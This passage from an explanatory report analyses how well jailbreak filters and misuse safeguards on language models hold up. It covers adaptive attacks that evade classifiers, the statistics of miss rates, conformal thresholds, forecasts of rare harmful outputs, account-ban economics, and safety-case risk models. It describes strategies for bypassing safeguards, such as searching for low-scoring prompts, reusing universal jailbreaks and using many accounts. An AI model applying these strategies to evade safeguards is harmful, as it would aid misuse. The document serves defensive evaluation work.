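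The filters are still weakest against rewritten attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed a fifth of them even though it was as capable as the model it was protecting, so a gap in capability doesn't fully explain the misses. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter.

Xin and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion, which also depends on the attacks tested. They collected 417 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones on similar topics, and tried ten published attacks on seven models. Some of these attacks succeed more than 90% of the time against a model without a filter, but at least one of the six filters could detect nearly every kind of attack. Most of these attacks were designed to get past a model's training, and the resulting prompts often have suspicious features that a filter can detect.

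Detection by at least one of the six filters offers limited reassurance, because one of them, PromptGuard, flagged every harmless prompt in the test. An operator who blocked whatever any of the six flagged would have blocked all of those harmless prompts. Llama Guard and o3 are more useful examples, and their results show that many published attacks would fail against a filtered system. Earlier studies that tested models without filters probably overstated the danger from these attacks.

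An attacker who knows about the filter can look for prompts that get past both it and the model. In Cunningham and colleagues' programme, paid testers made 569,000 attempts against the two-stage classifier without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside that programme found such jailbreaks, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

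## What tests show about residual harm, and what limits on attempts add

The testers chose those 569,000 attempts deliberately and learned from the results, so the attempts can't be treated as independent draws from one fixed distribution of prompts. If they could, finding no universal jailbreak would put the chance of one below about five in a million per attempt, with 95% confidence. The outsiders who succeeded must have tried something the testers hadn't.

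Suppose harmful prompts from some distribution get past a filter with probability r. The chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn) and falls to 5% when rn is about 3. If r were larger than 3/n, a test with no misses would happen less than one time in 20, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper limit on r. Zero misses in 3,000 trials give a limit of 0.1%, and a limit of one in a million requires three million trials without a miss. One miss raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

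The limit holds only for prompts drawn from the same distribution as the test prompts. By the density-ratio bound, an attacker who sends certain prompts a thousand times as often as the test did could turn a miss rate of 0.1% into 100%. The trials must also be independent. If testers write 30 harmful requests and make 100 small variations of each, the 3,000 results may contain little more information than 30 would, and the limit would then rise to about 10%. The limit also assumes that the grader recognises every miss, and it doubles if the grader overlooks half of the harmful answers.

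If developers adjust the filter after every miss and rerun the same prompts, they will eventually get a clean result. But by then the prompts have become training data, so the result no longer shows how well the filter handles new ones.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Many filters give each prompt a risk score and block it if the score reaches a threshold, which the operator has to choose. Conformal risk control, the method introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), chooses the threshold from a calibration set of examples with known labels. For an input filter, these could be n prompts that draw harmful answers when nothing blocks them. The operator counts the misses k at each possible threshold and picks the most lenient one for which

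(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ the target miss rate.

*Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives this rule for the case where each example is either a miss or not. The added 1 accounts for the next, unseen prompt.

With 999 calibration prompts and a target of 1%, the rule allows nine misses, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score in the set. The filter will miss the next harmful prompt only if that prompt scores below the threshold, which would put it among the ten lowest of all 1,000. If the new prompt is equally likely to have any rank, the chance of this is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. This holds however good or bad the scores are. But with a poor filter the threshold will be very low, so the filter will refuse many harmless prompts, and the guarantee doesn't limit how many.

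Conformal risk control bounds the miss rate only on average over possible calibration sets, so its guarantee is weaker than a 95% confidence limit. With 999 calibration prompts and no misses, it supports a target of 0.1%, while the 3/n rule gives a 95% limit of 0.3%.

*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method from the average loss to the average over the worst cases, but still needs two conditions. The first is that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. This is true if blocked prompts get no answer. It can fail in a system like Claude Fable 5.2, which sends blocked requests to an older model, because the older model may answer something the main model would have refused.

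The second condition is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration prompts and the next prompt is equally likely. An attacker who adapts to the filter violates this condition. They find and send only low-scoring prompts, so the new prompt ranks among the lowest ten every time, and the miss rate is 100% instead of 1%. The operator can add the attacker's prompts to the calibration set and choose a new threshold, but the attacker can then switch to others. If the attack prompts score about the same as harmless ones, any threshold that catches them will also block much of the ordinary traffic.

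### Forecasting failures too rare for a test

A model that gives no harmful answers in a test of 1,000 prompts may still give one in 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from near misses. A model that refuses a prompt in testing might still answer it once in a million tries, and this "elicitation probability" differs from prompt to prompt. For a harmful answer specified in advance, they could calculate the probability directly from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for the answer to appear.

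They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and use only the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values, suggests that the top scores will often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. So if ψ_n is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, then

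ψ_n ≈ A + B·log n.

The ten test scores determine A and B, and extending the line gives a forecast for larger n.

For example, suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. On a straight line it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in prompts:

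| One prompt in | Elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0.065 |

Nobody would have seen a harmful answer in the test, yet the worst of a million prompts should succeed about once in 15 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with a language model writing 100,000 prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, including tests with only 100 prompts, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must therefore have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude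 on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores.

They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each prompt gets a single answer,

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n).

This chance can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous, because many tiny probabilities add up. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for telltale keywords. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of its tries.

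Such a forecast is an estimate, not a guarantee. It relies on only ten scores, so a different test set can produce a different line, and a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, but a popular service receives far more. The most important limit for filters is that the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same distribution. The method can forecast what happens when people send a hundred times as many prompts of the same kind, but not what happens when an attacker invents a new kind. As Jones and colleagues suggest, an operator could rerun the forecast on live traffic to detect a rise in the highest elicitation probability before a failure occurs.

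### Many tries and many accounts

On its own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker's tries were independent draws from that set, then by the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, they would need 26 tries with Astra for a 90% chance of getting one past the model, and five with Sol. That is a real improvement, but 26 tries would take an afternoon. (OpenAI's classifiers would still have to miss the request as well.)

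An operator can make tries expensive by closing accounts. Suppose that each try succeeds unnoticed with probability p, that the filter flags it with probability d, and that otherwise nothing happens and the attacker tries again. The operator closes the account at the first flag. The attacker can succeed on the first try, or on the second after one uneventful try, and so on, so the chance of success before the first flag is

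p + (1 − p − d)p + (1 − p − d)²p + … = p/(p + d).

The last column of this table assumes that the attacker has 1,000 accounts:

| Succeeds unnoticed (p) | Flagged (d) | One account succeeds | At least one of 1,000 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.99% | practically 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.11% | 67% |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.10% | 64% |
| 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.011% | 11% |

Raising the flag rate from 90% to 99% makes little difference if p, the chance that a try succeeds, stays the same, because few accounts get a second try in either case. Better detection helps only if it lowers p by catching some of the tries that would have succeeded.

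Closing accounts at the first flag would also punish honest users. Suppose the filter flags 0.05% of harmless prompts, about the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their final design. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless prompts then has a 39% chance of losing their account. If the operator waits for the third flag, this falls to 1.4%, but the attacker's chance per account triples to 0.33%, and with 1,000 accounts it rises from 67% to 96%. (A chemist would fare worse than these averages suggest, because some people's harmless prompts set off the filter again and again.)

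All these figures assume that p and d stay the same across tries and accounts. Attackers learn from failures, which raises p. Operators can learn too, for instance by noticing that a group of accounts belongs to one person. OpenAI treats accounts it considers higher risk more cautiously, and has worked on safeguards that consider several conversations together. For a suspicious user, p may therefore fall after the first few tries.

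The formula also fails when attackers differ. Suppose that one attacker in a thousand has a technique that always works and the others have none that ever does. The average p is still 0.001, but an ordinary attacker with a thousand accounts never succeeds, while a thousand different attackers with one account each have a 63% chance of at least one success.

The result changes even more if the attacker can reuse a success. With p = 0.001 and d = 0.9, the attacker loses about 900 accounts per success on average. A project that needs ten answers would use up about 9,000 accounts if each answer required a separate search. If the first success reveals a technique that usually works again, the other nine answers require almost no additional accounts, and anyone who hears of the technique can get all ten with almost no losses. The formula then describes only the search for the technique, and the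 harm after that depends on how long the technique keeps working. OpenAI reproduces the jailbreaks that people report, fixes them and tests again. It also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first system using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours to jailbreak the second, which required a new technique. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

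AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and these jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The improvement was also uneven. Simple, widely available attacks still worked on some recent systems, and safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests outside biology. More capable models were not noticeably more robust. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and AISI attributes the rest mostly to the effort companies put into their defences.

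In a more recent test, AISI's testers needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The seven-hour test covered a different subject, so the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards have weakened. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the financial cost of an attack may become a more useful measure than hours of expert work.

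The research organisation FAR.AI measures the cost of jailbreaking a model in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The cost varied by a factor of more than a hundred across the four models tested.

Each of these figures comes from very few searches, and search times depend heavily on luck. If the expert were equally likely to succeed in any given minute, search times would follow an exponential distribution, and a single seven-hour search would be compatible with a true average anywhere from two to 280 hours. Even a fortyfold difference between two searches would arise by chance about one time in 20 if both systems were equally hard to break. Chance is a less likely explanation here because AISI found the first weakness already published, but the difference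 between six hours and seven could easily be chance.

### From hours of work to a level of risk

An operator still has to decide whether seven hours, or 70, is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn such a figure into an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. This one concerns a hypothetical assistant that could help novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that the assistant adds no more than a set amount to the expected harm per year.

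The developer first gives a red team, people paid to attack the system, a set of harmful requests that experts consider typical of such a project. The testers may word the requests however they like and take them in any order. The developer records how many requests each tester has got the system to fulfill after each hour of work, giving partial credit for partly useful answers. The developer then combines the resulting curves, one per tester, into an estimate of E(r), the extra time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards.

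The developer measures account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend little time looking for weaknesses. In the main test, the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their time. A second team works out the size of the penalty by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks. Experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't try. In the earlier example, with p = 0.001 and d = 0.9, an attacker loses 900 accounts for each success. If replacing an account takes 20 hours, each success takes 18,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work, so the bans would matter far more than the filter's effect on any single try. But after one reusable success, the attacker would rarely have to spend this time again.

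To get from time to risk, the model needs the number of attempts per year (a), the damage from a successful one (D), and the distribution of how long people persist before giving up, with density f(t). It also needs p(t), the chance of success for someone who persists for time t. The risk is then

R = a·D·∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The developer calculates this with no assistant and with the protected assistant, and the difference is the added risk. Experts estimate p(t) for the world without an assistant and, after testing what the model can do, for an assistant with no safeguards. The safeguards then stretch the second curve. If a novice makes Q requests per week, they reach request r after r/Q weeks without safeguards and after r/Q + E(r) weeks with them, so

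p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people a year make an attempt, each working 40 hours a week and sending ten requests a week. In one version, the safeguards add eight hours to the four that each request already takes, so any given stage takes three times as long to reach. In another, the attacker spends one week finding a universal jailbreak, after which the safeguards have no effect.

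| Gives up after | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with unprotected assistant | Eight extra hours per request | One week's search, then free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.05% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 0.05% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.89% |
| 36 weeks | 10% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% | 4.83% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.065 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

The unprotected assistant adds about 0.8 successes a year. Safeguards that add eight hours of work to every request remove more than 90% of this, while those that require a single week's search remove only about 10%. Whether the attacker must repeat the work for each request therefore matters at least as much as how long it takes. AISI's experts took seven hours to find a universal jailbreak, so against an equally skilled attacker, the safeguards in this example would achieve even less than in the last column.

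If a novice needs 50 times as long, the search takes almost nine weeks. Successes then fall to about 0.37 a year, nearly all of them by the people who persist for 36 weeks. A long one-time search deters impatient attackers, but persistent attackers, who were already the most dangerous, can still complete it.

### What the developer does when a safeguard fails

The safety case also covers the time after release, when many more people look for weaknesses. The developer keeps the red team working and lets it search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a novice might. The developer also updates the classifiers daily to block jailbreaks that have been discovered. If the model predicts that the risk will exceed the limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

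To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. People partway through a project start progressing as fast as they would with an unprotected assistant, but the risk rises gradually because a project still takes weeks or months. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the limit, so a developer who responds within one month keeps it below that limit. The argument fails for harm that takes only a few days or a handful of requests, and Clymer and colleagues leave that case open.

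### Premises open to dispute

Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They list six assumptions behind it and say that some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk. Making every assumption conservative could cause too many false alarms, which would burden companies needlessly.

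Some of the numbers that go into the risk estimate are hard to choose even conservatively. The estimate is proportional to both the number of attempts and the damage per success, so a tenfold error in either produces a tenfold error in the result. Successful attempts at large-scale harm are rare, so experts have little data to correct their guesses.

The model also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by saving time. If the assistant lets a novice do something they could never have done alone, or encourages people to try who otherwise wouldn't, the number of attempts and the shape of the curve both change. News of a working jailbreak might also attract more attempts, but the simulation keeps their number and spacing fixed.

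Another assumption is that novices will send the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. Attackers who notice which questions get through may instead plan the project around those questions. Letting the red team choose the order accounts for part of this, but only for requests the experts thought to include.

The safety case requires each red-team tester to be more skilled, on average, than an individual novice. That is less reassuring if people share or sell jailbreaks, because what matters then is how long it takes the first of many thousands of users to find one, and some of those users aren't novices. FAR.AI's estimate of $14,000 to jailbreak the two strongest systems is a lower limit, but it is less than half of the $30,000 that a novice in this model may have, so a novice might be able to afford it.

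The assumption about response time is probably the weakest, because the month starts only when the developer notices a problem. The red team will quickly learn of a jailbreak posted on a public forum. But someone who keeps a jailbreak private, and whose prompts the filter doesn't flag, may leave no sign of it. If the developer takes four months to find out, then on the simulation's timetable the risk will have been above the limit for a month before the response begins.
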